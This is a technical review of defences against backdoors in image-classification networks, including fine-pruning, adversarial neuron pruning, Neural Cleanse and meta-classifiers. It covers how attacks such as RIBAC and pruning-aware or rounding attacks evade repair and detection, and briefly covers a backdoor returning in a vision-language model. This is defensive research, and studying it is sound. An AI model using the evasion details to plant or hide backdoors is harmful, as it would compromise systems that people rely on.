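STRIP leaves the network unchanged and has to check every input. Repair methods change the weights once so that the trigger stops working, and the repaired network then runs at its usual speed. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed the repair method that most later studies use for comparison. The method relies on the finding from the stop-sign experiments that some neurons become active only when the trigger is in the picture.

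### How fine-pruning works

The defender needs a small set of clean inputs but does not need to know the trigger. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A neuron here is a whole output channel, meaning one filter applied across the image.)
2. Remove the least active neuron, then the next least active, and so on, checking clean accuracy each time.
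3. Stop when accuracy falls below a limit set in advance.
4. Retrain what remains on the clean inputs for a short time. This step is also called fine-tuning.

The first neurons pruned usually respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The defender next removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, which lowers ASR while accuracy holds. After that, the defender starts removing neurons needed for clean inputs. The defender can measure only accuracy, and so has to keep pruning until accuracy drops.

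Retraining recovers the lost accuracy and can also overwrite a backdoor in neurons that clean inputs use. It does little to neurons that are dormant on clean data, because training changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it. Pruning removes those dormant neurons, so the two steps complement each other.

### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues tested three attacks. A particular pair of sunglasses made a face recognition network identify any wearer as one target person. A noise pattern made a speech network classify each spoken digit as the next one. A Post-it note made a traffic-sign network misclassify the sign, and any wrong answer counted as a success. For that attack, they measured ASR as the proportional fall in accuracy when the trigger was present.

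Pruning alone did well at first. When pruning stopped after a 4% loss of accuracy, the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. The sharp drop came only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons.

They then considered an attacker who expects the defender to prune. In this pruning-aware attack, clean and triggered inputs activate the same small group of neurons, about 3% of the layer in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network. The other neurons are decoys that stay dormant on all inputs, so the defender removes them first. Once pruning reaches the backdoor, it also removes neurons the network needs for its ordinary task. In the face network, ASR did not drop until clean accuracy was below 23%. In the speech network, the defender had to give up 55% of accuracy instead of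 4% for the same protection.

The table shows what happened when they added retraining. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent.

| Network and attack | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
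| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Signs, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning almost eliminated the face and speech backdoors and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. It worked less well on traffic signs, where an ASR of 28.8% means that the network still correctly classified only about 62% of signs with a Post-it note.

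Liu and colleagues explain that, against the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only the decoy neurons and retraining removes the backdoor. The speech result does not quite fit this explanation. Retraining alone left ASR at 52%, while pruning followed by retraining brought it to zero, and it is unclear why removing neurons that never respond would make such a difference. Perhaps pruning also removed some working neurons, so retraining had to rebuild part of the network's ordinary behaviour without the backdoor.

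### Why compact models are harder to repair

The pruning-aware attack produces a pruned network with a backdoor and then adds decoys. A compact model lacks even the decoys. An attack such as RIBAC, which learns the pruning mask and the backdoor together, can put clean and backdoor behaviour in the same surviving weights, so that further pruning damages both. Non-malicious compression causes a related problem, because if it has already removed the dormant neurons, the defender can remove few more before accuracy suffers.

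The shortage of spare neurons is most obvious after structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, while unstructured pruning can leave every neuron in place. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 neurons with 4,608 incoming weights each. RIBAC keeps the same share of weights in each layer, so at 32× compression a neuron in that layer keeps 144 of its incoming weights on average. Fine-pruning may therefore still have 512 neurons to rank, and some of them could be dormant on clean data. Counting the neurons that stay active on clean images would show how many are spare.

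Compression also constrains retraining, because the defender has to hold the removed weights at zero to keep the network compact. At 32× compression, only about 3% of the weights can change. It is hard to predict whether this favours the attacker or the defender, since the backdoor has fewer weights available, but retraining also has fewer ways to remove it without losing accuracy.

### Pruning for size does not remove backdoors reliably

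Fine-pruning removes parts of a network to clean it of a backdoor. Ordinary compression is less likely to clean the network, because it usually selects weights to remove without regard to triggers and stops while the network is still accurate.

In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pruned backdoored image classifiers by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining. Clean accuracy and ASR both stayed close to the unpruned network's until they had removed about 90% of the weights. After they removed more than 99%, one CIFAR-10 network still had an ASR of 94.49%, though its clean accuracy had fallen to 11.38%. They conclude that backdoor features survive pruning better than ordinary ones.

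The result at extreme compression is ambiguous. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, and a network that put nearly every image in the target class, with or without a trigger, would have much the same accuracy and ASR. Interpreting the 94.49% ASR therefore also requires knowing how often the network assigns untriggered images to that class. Nobody would deploy a network with 11% accuracy, so the results below 90% matter more to a customer.

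Those results are also limited because Chen and colleagues retrained on the poisoned data, which probably kept reinforcing the backdoor. Retraining on clean data after pruning might weaken it. If the pruning removed the least active neurons, the process would resemble fine-pruning and could remove a backdoor that the attacker had not tried to protect. But a customer cannot count on this, and pruning can even activate a backdoor, as in the attacks by Tian and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues.

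### RIBAC was tested only against pruning

Phan and colleagues report that RIBAC defeats fine-pruning. They recorded activations in the last convolutional layer and gradually pruned neurons according to those activations. Clean accuracy and ASR fell together, but ASR stayed higher throughout, so pruning alone fails against RIBAC. If a customer needs 90% accuracy, for example, ASR is still above 90% when pruning has to stop.

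However, they describe only the pruning stage and mention no retraining on clean data. Unless they retrained without reporting it, the stronger half of fine-pruning remains untested against RIBAC. This matters because the pruning-aware attack of 2018 also survived pruning, but retraining then reduced its ASR to zero on faces and speech.

Retraining might help against RIBAC, because if clean and triggered images use the same weights, retraining on clean images will change those weights. A faint trigger does not seem to protect a backdoor either. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran fine-pruning with retraining on an uncompressed CIFAR-10 network backdoored with WaNet, the warping attack, and ASR fell from 98.90% to 0.66%.

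However, RIBAC's triggers may be partly ordinary adversarial perturbations, and retraining on clean images does not directly train a network to resist those. A proper test would retrain the RIBAC network with its mask fixed and measure ASR again. It would also add the missing control by applying the same repair to a clean pruned network with its own triggers. If the RIBAC network's ASR fell only to the clean network's level, the repair would have removed the backdoor but left a weakness that pruned networks have anyway.

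### Later repair methods

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that are sensitive to small changes instead of dormant ones. When they changed neurons slightly to increase errors on clean images, backdoored networks made more errors than clean networks. In most of these errors, the backdoored network assigned the image to the attacker's target class, even though no trigger was present. They attribute this to the changes activating backdoor neurons that clean images normally leave dormant.

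Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1. Leaving out the bias terms, it looks for the mask m that minimises

α × L(m ⊙ w) + (1 − α) × max L((m + δ) ⊙ w)

where L is the loss on clean images, w is the weights, and the maximum is over changes δ up to a fixed size. The left-hand term keeps the network accurate, and the right-hand term keeps it accurate under the worst such change. The defender then removes the neurons with the smallest mask values. ANP does no retraining, and because a ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, 500 clean images were enough to choose the mask.

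ANP also searches every layer, whereas Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional one. The choice of layer can greatly affect both ASR and clean accuracy. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang removed two neurons from the second layer, which left an ASR of 0.43% and clean accuracy of 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from a later layer left an ASR of 4.42% and clean accuracy of 92.48%.

Other methods keep all the neurons and improve the retraining. Zhu and colleagues show that plain retraining can fail because the network already classifies the clean images well, so training on them produces very small gradients and hardly changes the weights. On CIFAR-10, plain retraining reduced the ASR of an attack that blends a whole picture into each image only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

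FT-SAM relies on the observation that backdoor neurons often have large weights. Before each update, it shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on clean data, with larger shifts for larger weights. It then uses the gradient at the shifted position to update the original weights. This changes the backdoor neurons more than plain retraining does.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) retrains a copy of the network on clean data, then uses that copy as a teacher for the backdoored network. Another method, i-BAU, searches for a pattern that makes the network misclassify many images, then trains the network to resist that pattern. It may work better against RIBAC than the other methods, since it should work on such a pattern whether or not an attacker planted it. This is a conjecture based on how i-BAU works and would need testing.

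Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 against ten attacks, giving each defence clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table shows the averages in per cent.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.24 | 95.71 |
| Plain retraining | 91.83 | 38.81 |
| ANP | 90.80 | 30.12 |
| NAD | 91.49 | 23.69 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.14 | 21.72 |
| i-BAU | 88.19 | 5.73 |
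| FT-SAM | 92.10 | 2.47 |

These rankings vary greatly between studies. Against the attack that blends in a whole picture, ANP left an ASR of 57.38% in this comparison but only 0.46% in Wu and Wang's. Fine-pruning left 8.32% here but 65.39% in their test, where it had only a fifth as much clean data. The studies also used slightly different networks and settings.

*TARE* (2026) found similar instability in BackdoorBench, a standard benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences. The benchmark's retraining method left an average ASR of 1.5% on the benchmark's own backdoored networks but 36.9% on those trained for the study. The study's version of NAD at first removed none of 14 backdoors because its teacher, a retrained copy of the network, still had the backdoor. With a better teacher, it removed 13. The study also corrected three faults in its fine-pruning, which now reapplies the pruning mask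 after every training step. Without this, retraining can bring removed neurons back, an error that would be easy to make when repairing a compact model.

The closest evidence on compact models comes from MobileNet-V2, a network designed to be small. Wu and Wang removed a backdoor from it with ANP, so low capacity does not rule out repair. But the margin was narrower than for a larger network. They had to remove about 5% of a ResNet-18's neurons to bring ASR down, while MobileNet-V2 lost much of its accuracy when they removed more than 5%. They also had to use a smaller limit on the changes δ, because the method failed to converge with the usual one. Repair could be harder still if an attacker chooses which weights survive compression, which experiments on a network designed to be small do not test.

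### Repaired backdoors can return

A backdoor can partly survive repair even when the ASR is low afterwards. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained repaired networks on a small dataset that included a few triggered images. Networks repaired with ANP regained about 82% ASR on average, and those repaired with FST, a retraining method, about 85%. Clean networks retrained in the same way did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired networks must have kept some of it.

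An attacker who can retrain the deployed network already has a lot of control over it, so this experiment mainly measures how thorough the repair was. Min and colleagues also demonstrate an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and adds an image-specific perturbation to the triggered input. This raised ASR on repaired networks by about 66 points on average. Their initial version also fooled clean networks, so they changed the objective to prevent that and confirmed that ASR on clean networks stayed low. The RIBAC experiments lack this kind of control.

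How far a repair moves the weights seems to explain the difference. Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original. For most repair methods, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the original's share was more than half. When they repaired a network by training it on images with the real trigger and correct labels, ASR stayed at or below 2% until the original's share exceeded 80%.

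In practice, a defender does not have the trigger, so path-aware minimization uses a reconstructed one. It calculates each update from a point partway back towards the backdoored network, which pushes the weights further from that network. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the repair left an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.24%, which rose only to 4.55% after retraining on triggered images. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. The repair depends on how well the defender can reconstruct the trigger, and *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that the repair's reconstruction method is unreliable for some attacks.

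Backdoors can also return after fine-pruning in larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied fine-pruning to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and found that further training on as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate.

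## Inspecting the model: Neural Cleanse and attention maps

Path-aware minimization, like any repair that trains a network to ignore its trigger, needs a good reconstruction of that trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) shows how to reconstruct it from the network's weights and some correctly labelled clean images. The defender can use the same procedure to check whether the network seems to have a backdoor and which class it targets.

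A pattern has to change images a great deal to make a clean network classify them all as "horse". If the network has a backdoor for "horse", adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest pattern that works on all images is no larger than the trigger. A defender using Neural Cleanse therefore measures the smallest pattern for each class and looks for one that is unusually small.

### Reconstructing the trigger

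A candidate trigger consists of a pattern of colours Δ and a mask m. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original colour. Adding the trigger turns an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

For each class t, the defender uses gradient descent to find the mask and pattern that

minimise L(x′, t) + λ × |m|

The loss L is low when the network classifies the altered images as t. The norm |m| is the sum of the mask values, so it measures the size of the trigger, and λ sets the weight given to that size. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still makes the network classify more than 99% of the clean images as t.

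This gives one norm per class. The defender then calculates how far each norm lies from the median, relative to the usual spread. As *BELT* (2023) writes out the formula,

anomaly index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of the distances between the norms and their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. A class counts as backdoored if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

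Suppose a network has five classes, with norms of 20, 50, 55, 60 and 65. The median is 55, the distances from it are 35, 5, 0, 5 and 10, and the median distance is 5. The index of the first class is 35 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 4.7, so the defender flags it. Doubling all five norms would not change the index, because it depends only on their relative sizes.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The triggers covered about 1% of the image in four of them and 7% in the other two. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2. However, the method also flagged 23 clean classes in a backdoored face network with 1,283 classes, and Tian and colleagues found that a threshold of 2 sometimes causes many false alarms.

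The reconstructed triggers sent more than 97.5% of images to the target class, but they did not always match the originals. One face network's square trigger had a norm of 3,481, while its reconstruction had a norm of only 311 and appeared in a different part of the image. A defender can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger.

### Three assumptions

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and confined to one area, that only a few classes are targets, and that the defender can calculate gradients through the network. The defender can still do this after pruning, but standard tools may not calculate gradients for a network stored in 8-bit integers.

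Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the limit on trigger size by enlarging a white square on 32 × 32 pictures of traffic signs. Once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the target class's norm was similar to those of the other classes and the index fell below 2. The limit was higher for the face network with 1,283 classes, where they detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image.

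RIBAC's trigger covers the whole image but changes no pixel by more than 4/255. A mask of only zeros and ones would have a norm of 1,024 if it covered a 32 × 32 image, but fractional values make the norm much smaller. If the pattern is white, a mask value of 0.03 raises a pixel from 120 to about 124, and using 0.03 at every pixel gives a norm of only about 31. Covering the whole image therefore does not by itself prevent Neural Cleanse from finding a trigger.

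Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to RIBAC's trigger, though. The same mask value raises a dark pixel of 20 by about 7 and a bright pixel of 240 by less than 1, while RIBAC adds the same amount to both. Penalising the norm also favours large changes to a few influential pixels over tiny changes everywhere. The search may therefore settle on a compact pattern unrelated to the backdoor, and it can find such patterns for clean classes too. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), for example, the trigger reconstructed for the CIFAR-10 class "airplane" resembles an actual aeroplane. The paper also notes that the search can get stuck and miss even the visible patches it was designed to find.

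An all-to-all attack violates the assumption about target classes, and how it does so depends on the number of triggers. If each class has its own trigger, as in RIBAC, every class has a shortcut, and the five norms might be 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. Their median is 20, the MAD is 2, and the index of the smallest norm is only 1.3, although all five classes are backdoored. In the original experiments on traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors.

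In those experiments, Wang, Yao and colleagues still recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored class, and only the comparison between classes failed. A defender who knew what norms to expect from a clean network of the same kind might notice that all the norms were too low. For a pruned network, the defender would need a clean network pruned to the same size.

In an all-to-all attack, such as the one in the BadNets digit experiment, the same trigger changes each class to a different target, so a 3 is classified as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. A search for one pattern that turns every digit into a 4 may find nothing unusual, because the trigger does this only to a 3. The defender can instead reconstruct a trigger for each pair of true class and target class. Ten classes give 90 pairs, and the attack uses ten of them, so those ten can stand out from the rest.

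*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that this search found all the backdoored pairs for every attack tested except the all-to-all BadNets attack and both versions of WaNet, the warping attack. With WaNet, the reconstructed triggers were small for clean pairs too. The search might not help against RIBAC's all-to-all attack either. If each of its triggers works on images from any class, all 90 pairs have a shortcut, so none is an outlier.

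### RIBAC's results

Phan and colleagues report that RIBAC's anomaly index was below 2 on every dataset they tested with Neural Cleanse, and close to the clean network's on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They do not state the compression ratio for these tests or whether the attack was all-to-one or all-to-all. The attack type matters because an all-to-all attack with a separate trigger for each class could evade the outlier test even if the triggers were visible patches.

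Other results suggest that a faint trigger is enough to evade Neural Cleanse. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested unpruned networks with several faint triggers. On CIFAR-10, the highest anomaly index was 0.81 when all the triggers shared one target class and 1.65 when each had its own, compared with 1.32 for a clean network. On Tiny-ImageNet, Neural Cleanse did flag the network with several target classes, but it failed to reconstruct the true triggers.

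There is also some evidence that Neural Cleanse can work when the attacker inserts the backdoor during compression. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attacker who receives a clean network to quantize and creates the backdoor by choosing which weights to round up or down. The trigger was a 6 × 6 pixel patch on a 32 × 32 image. The target class had an anomaly index above 2 in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset, ranging from 2.24 to 2.65. In the other two, both with vision transformers, it was 1.94 and 1.78.

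This scenario is close to RIBAC's but uses a patch instead of a faint trigger and quantization instead of pruning. RIBAC's low index is therefore more likely due to its trigger, though Neural Cleanse's margin was small even against the patch. UMD, a later method that groups suspicious pairs of classes, correctly identified backdoored pairs in only four of the nine combinations.

### What a heat map can show

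Phan and colleagues also inspected RIBAC with GradCAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that support a prediction. The tool usually works on the last convolutional layer, where each channel has its own map of activations over the image. For a chosen class, the heat map is

max(0, Σₖ aₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is the activation map of channel k, and aₖ is the average gradient of the class's score with respect to that map. A channel therefore counts for more if increasing its activations would raise the score. The tool enlarges the result and lays it over the image.

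A visible trigger can show up clearly in a heat map. In the stop-sign example, the heat map for "speed limit" should be brightest around the yellow square. Phan and colleagues found that the heat maps for RIBAC looked similar to those of a clean network, and concluded that the attack passes the inspection.

The similarity is weak evidence that the network is clean. RIBAC's trigger covers the whole image, so the map has no single spot to highlight. The map also shows which regions supported a class, but not which features the network used there. If the brightest region is on a cat, the network may be responding to the cat or to the faint pattern on top of it. The map is also coarse. In the usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the last convolutional layer has 4 × 4 positions, so each covers 8 × 8 pixels.

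Phan and colleagues compared example images by eye and did not score them, so their comparison gives no detection rate or false positive rate. A defender inspecting a newly delivered network also has only clean images, which do not activate the backdoor, so the heat maps would not show the trigger's effect. Heat maps are more useful for checking suspicious inputs once the network is running, mainly when the trigger is a patch.

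### Learning from examples of backdoored networks

Meta-classifiers learn to recognise backdoored networks from examples, so the defender does not have to specify what a backdoor looks like. The best-known one, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), comes from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). It works as follows:

1. The defender trains many networks for the same task, called shadow models. Some are clean, with different starting weights, and others have a variety of backdoors.
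2. The defender feeds the same set of query inputs to every shadow model and joins each model's outputs into one long list of numbers.
3. A further classifier, the meta-classifier, learns to tell the clean lists from the backdoored ones. Training also adjusts the queries to make the two kinds easier to distinguish.
4. The defender feeds the final queries to the suspect network, and the meta-classifier labels its list.

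For example, ten queries to a network with ten classes yield 100 numbers. The queries need not contain the attacker's trigger, because the method relies on backdoor training also affecting the network's outputs on other inputs.

A meta-classifier could suit compressed networks because it needs only the suspect network's outputs, so the defender can inspect a model stored in integers. The trigger can also have any size. However, the shadow models have to resemble the suspect network. Pruning changes a network's outputs, and a meta-classifier trained on full-size networks could mistake those changes for a backdoor or miss a real one. To inspect a network like RIBAC's, the defender would probably need pruned shadow models, including some that acquired their backdoor during pruning.

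Phan and colleagues did not test RIBAC against a meta-classifier. MNTD performed poorly against the rounding attack. One possible reason is that choosing the rounding direction moves each weight by less than one quantization step, so the network's answers to the queries may differ little from those of a network quantized without the attack.

### Trigger reconstruction since Neural Cleanse

Later methods reconstruct triggers that are not small patches. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) trains a pair of networks to convert images from pixels into another representation and back. It searches for the mask and pattern in that representation, where a colour filter or a warp may need only a small change. It also requires the reconstructed trigger to activate a small group of internal features that determine the prediction regardless of the rest of the image. Without this requirement, the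 average success rate of reconstructed triggers on one network fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

The table compares the two methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the percentage of unseen test images that the model assigns to the target class when the reconstructed trigger is applied.

| Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 92.40 | 99.61 |
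| Picture blended over the image | 90.75 | 99.74 |
| Wave pattern over the image | 89.69 | 99.17 |
| Kelvin colour filter | 67.46 | 94.57 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 61.90 | 99.95 |
| Reduced colour depth | 55.83 | 99.33 |

Neural Cleanse did nearly as well on the blended picture and the wave pattern as on the patch, although the first two cover the whole image. This agrees with the mask calculation above. But those patterns are usually much stronger than 4/255, so the result may not extend to RIBAC.

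Reconstructing a working trigger also does not prove that a network has a backdoor, because a method that can transform the whole image might find an effective transformation for a clean network too. UNICORN still limits the size of the mask, by default to 10% of the new representation. Its main experiments did not include pruned or quantized networks. The closest to a compact model was MobileNet-V2, on which the reconstructed triggers had success rates between 82% and 99%.

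Later research gives reasons for both optimism and doubt about faint triggers. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a backdoored network's output often changes slowly around inputs that contain the trigger, so patterns close to the trigger also work and a gradient search has a larger target. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* likewise argues that a defender only has to find some pattern that activates the backdoor. But the alternative triggers in that study were calculated separately for each image, while Neural Cleanse needs one pattern that works on many images. The study leaves such universal alternatives to future work.

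*Checkerboard* (2026) reports that BTI-DBF, a 2024 defence, clearly failed on a trigger that covers the whole image. BTI-DBF trains a generator to separate an image's normal content from possible trigger features. The backdoored network's predictions on the generated images were spread almost evenly over the classes, so the reconstruction had not activated the backdoor. *Checkerboard* suggests that BTI-DBF relies on the trigger and the normal content being in different places. RIBAC's trigger overlaps with the content in the same way.

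Some backdoors may also be impossible to find even with a better search. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on uncompressed networks for which Neural Cleanse and UNICORN did little better than guessing. It also proves, under a standard hardness assumption, that no efficient detector can do much better.

*DeBackdoor* (2025) may be the most promising method against RIBAC. It searches for triggers by running the network repeatedly and measuring how often each candidate succeeds. As *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes, this needs neither a large set of clean images nor access to the weights. It could therefore also run on integer models. The method has detected backdoors from LIRA, an attack with faint, learned triggers that Phan and colleagues compare with RIBAC. It did so by searching for blended patterns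 with a tight limit on their strength, so a defender has to choose a suitable kind of trigger to look for.

DeBackdoor flags a network if the best candidate trigger's success rate, measured on a smoothed scale, exceeds 95%. This threshold could help separate backdoors from ordinary adversarial perturbations, which had a much lower average success rate on the clean network that Matachana and colleagues attacked. The gap might be smaller on a heavily pruned network, which could be easier to fool. No published study seems to have tested DeBackdoor, UNICORN or BTI-DBF on RIBAC or on similar networks with a backdoor added during pruning.

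## Standard defences on quantized models

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by calculating how the network's prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. Software that runs quantized networks often cannot do this calculation, and without it the search can fail in a way that makes the network appear free of backdoors. This probably happened in Pandey and Ye's study, the most direct published test of standard defences on quantized networks. Their results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that 8-bit quantization neutralises all five defences they tried.

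### Five defences at three precisions

Pandey and Ye trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Both had a BadNets backdoor, in which a white 3 × 3-pixel square in the bottom right corner makes the network classify any image as class 0. They then ran the defences on each network at full precision (FP32), after 8-bit dynamic quantization (INT8), and after simulated 4-bit quantization (INT4). Dynamic quantization stores weights as integers and rounds activations while the network runs. The INT4 simulation rounds every weight to one of 16 values but then converts it back to floating point, so the network still computes in 32 bits.

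The defences included Neural Cleanse, STRIP, a version of fine-pruning, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. The last two were designed to find poisoned images in training data. Activation Clustering splits the images of each class into two groups according to the activations just before the final layer. It flags a class if the groups are well separated and the smaller one is a sizeable minority. In CIFAR-10's class 0, for example, genuine aeroplanes should form one group and mislabelled images with a white square the other. Spectral Signatures searches the same activations for a direction along which a few images lie far from the rest.

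| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Neural Cleanse | Other four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FP32 | 90.8 | 99.8 | detected | all missed |
| CIFAR-10, INT8 | 90.8 | 99.8 | missed | all missed |
| CIFAR-10, INT4 | 52.7 | 91.0 | missed | all missed |
| GTSRB, FP32 | 96.0 | 99.4 | detected | all missed |
| GTSRB, INT8 | 96.0 | 99.4 | missed | all missed |
| GTSRB, INT4 | 95.6 | 99.3 | detected | all missed |

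The defences found the backdoor in 2 of 10 tests at FP32, 0 of 10 at INT8 and 1 of 10 at INT4, while the attack success rate never fell below 91%. Each dataset had only one network, so the drop from 20% to 0% between FP32 and INT8 reflects just two changed results, both for Neural Cleanse.

### How much of the network was 8-bit?

Quantizing to INT8 changed accuracy and ASR by less than 0.1 percentage points each. Eight-bit rounding usually does little harm, but in this case there may have been almost nothing to round.

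The experiments used PyTorch 2.0, a common software library for neural networks. According to that version's documentation, *Quantization*, dynamic quantization covers linear layers, which compute weighted sums of all their inputs, and recurrent layers, which process sequences, but not convolutions. In *Cannot quantize nn.Conv2d with dynamic Quantization*, the PyTorch user babak_hss described trying to quantize a small network with one convolutional and one linear layer. PyTorch converted only the linear layer, although the user had asked for both.

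A ResNet-18 consists of convolutions except for its final layer, which turns 512 activations into one score per class. For CIFAR-10, that layer has 5,120 weights, about 0.05% of the network's roughly 11 million. For GTSRB, which has 43 classes, it has 22,016 weights, or about 0.2%. If the function worked as documented, it reduced the CIFAR-10 model's size by about 15 kilobytes, from about 45 megabytes.

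Dynamic quantization is an unusual way to compress a ResNet-18. The documentation recommends it for recurrent networks and transformers, and gives convolutional networks as a typical use of static quantization. Static quantization converts convolutions as well, and uses a calibration set to choose the step sizes for the activations. The INT8 results are therefore weak evidence of how the defences would perform on a ResNet-18 that a company had compressed to 8 bits.

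The INT8 results also contain fewer separate tests than the table suggests. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures use the activations that enter the final layer, which come from convolutions that PyTorch did not quantize. The fine-pruning test also measures activations, and all of a ResNet-18's neurons except the class scores are in those convolutions. For these three defences, the INT8 test repeated the FP32 test on practically the same numbers. Only Neural Cleanse and STRIP use the network's output, so quantization could have affected only their results.

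### The same norm for every class

Rounding one layer to 8 bits barely changes a network, yet it made Neural Cleanse fail on both datasets. The trigger norms for CIFAR-10 strongly suggest why.

At full precision, the norm for class 0 was 215.6, the median over the classes was 282.1, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) was 15.4. The anomaly index is 66.5 / (1.4826 × 15.4), or about 2.9, which is above the usual threshold of 2. On the INT8 network, the norm was 27.9 for every class. The MAD was therefore zero and the index is undefined (0/0), so changing the threshold would not help.

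Pandey and Ye suggest that quantized weights replace the smooth loss with plateaus and jumps, causing the search to settle into one poor solution for all classes. But the search changes only the image, not the weights. If a network computes in floating point, its output varies continuously with the image no matter how coarse the weights are. Rounding the activations does create plateaus, but in this network that should happen only at the input to the final layer. The INT4 result also counts against their explanation, because Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor on GTSRB even though INT4 rounding is much coarser than INT8 rounding and affected every layer.

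A missing gradient explains the norms better. Neural Cleanse calculates gradients backwards from the class scores, through the final layer and the rest of the network, to the image. According to PyTorch, quantized operators support only the forward pass, from image to prediction, so a single quantized layer at the end would stop gradients from reaching anything before it.

The search could still have run without an error message, because the gradient of its penalty on mask size does not pass through the network. Suppose that increasing one mask value would lower the network's error at a rate of 0.5 and raise the penalty at a rate of 0.01. A working search increases the value. If the gradient of the error is missing, only the penalty's 0.01 remains, so the search decreases the value. This happens at every pixel and for every class, so ten searches that start from the same mask also end with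 the same mask.

A defender who requests only the gradient through the network is more likely to notice a problem. In *How can I get the gradient of quantized tensor?*, Rahul reports that PyTorch stopped with an error when he requested gradients for a quantized input.

The gradient may have been very small instead of absent. Android's *quantized backward*, a copy of a PyTorch source file, defines a gradient for the dynamically quantized linear layer but multiplies it by the activation step. If the activations range from 0 to 5, the step is 5/255, or about 0.02, and the gradient shrinks about fiftyfold. The size penalty would not shrink, so it could dominate the search much as it would with no gradient. It is unclear whether version 2.0 already worked like this.

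Measuring how often each reconstructed pattern causes the misclassification would have helped to distinguish a failed search from a real result. Pandey and Ye write that the shared solution still causes the misclassification, but they report no success rates. If the pattern for each class sent only about 10% of CIFAR-10 images to that class, the rate expected by chance, the search had found nothing. This check needs only predictions, which an INT8 network can supply. The original Neural Cleanse adjusts the size penalty to keep the success rate high, but their version, as they describe it, used a fixed penalty weight of 0.01.

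(The norms suggest that even the full-precision search did not get close to the smallest pattern. The attacker's square covers nine pixels, so its norm is 9, or 27 if the norm counts the three colour channels separately. The search returned 215.6. It detected the backdoor because class 0 was still easier to reach than the other classes.)

The most direct test of the explanation would be to store the final layer's rounded weights as floating-point numbers and run Neural Cleanse again. The index should return to about 2.9 if the missing gradient was the problem. If it stayed below 2, the rounding itself would be the cause.

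### Defences that failed before quantization

The other four defences missed the backdoor at full precision, so their failures on quantized networks cannot be due to quantization. Pandey and Ye attribute the misses to settings they took from the original papers without tuning, but the test design may matter more.

Their protocol gives each defence a network and a set of clean images. That is enough for Neural Cleanse, but Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures need a dataset in which some images are poisoned. If these two defences received only clean images, the aeroplane class contained no poisoned group for them to find.

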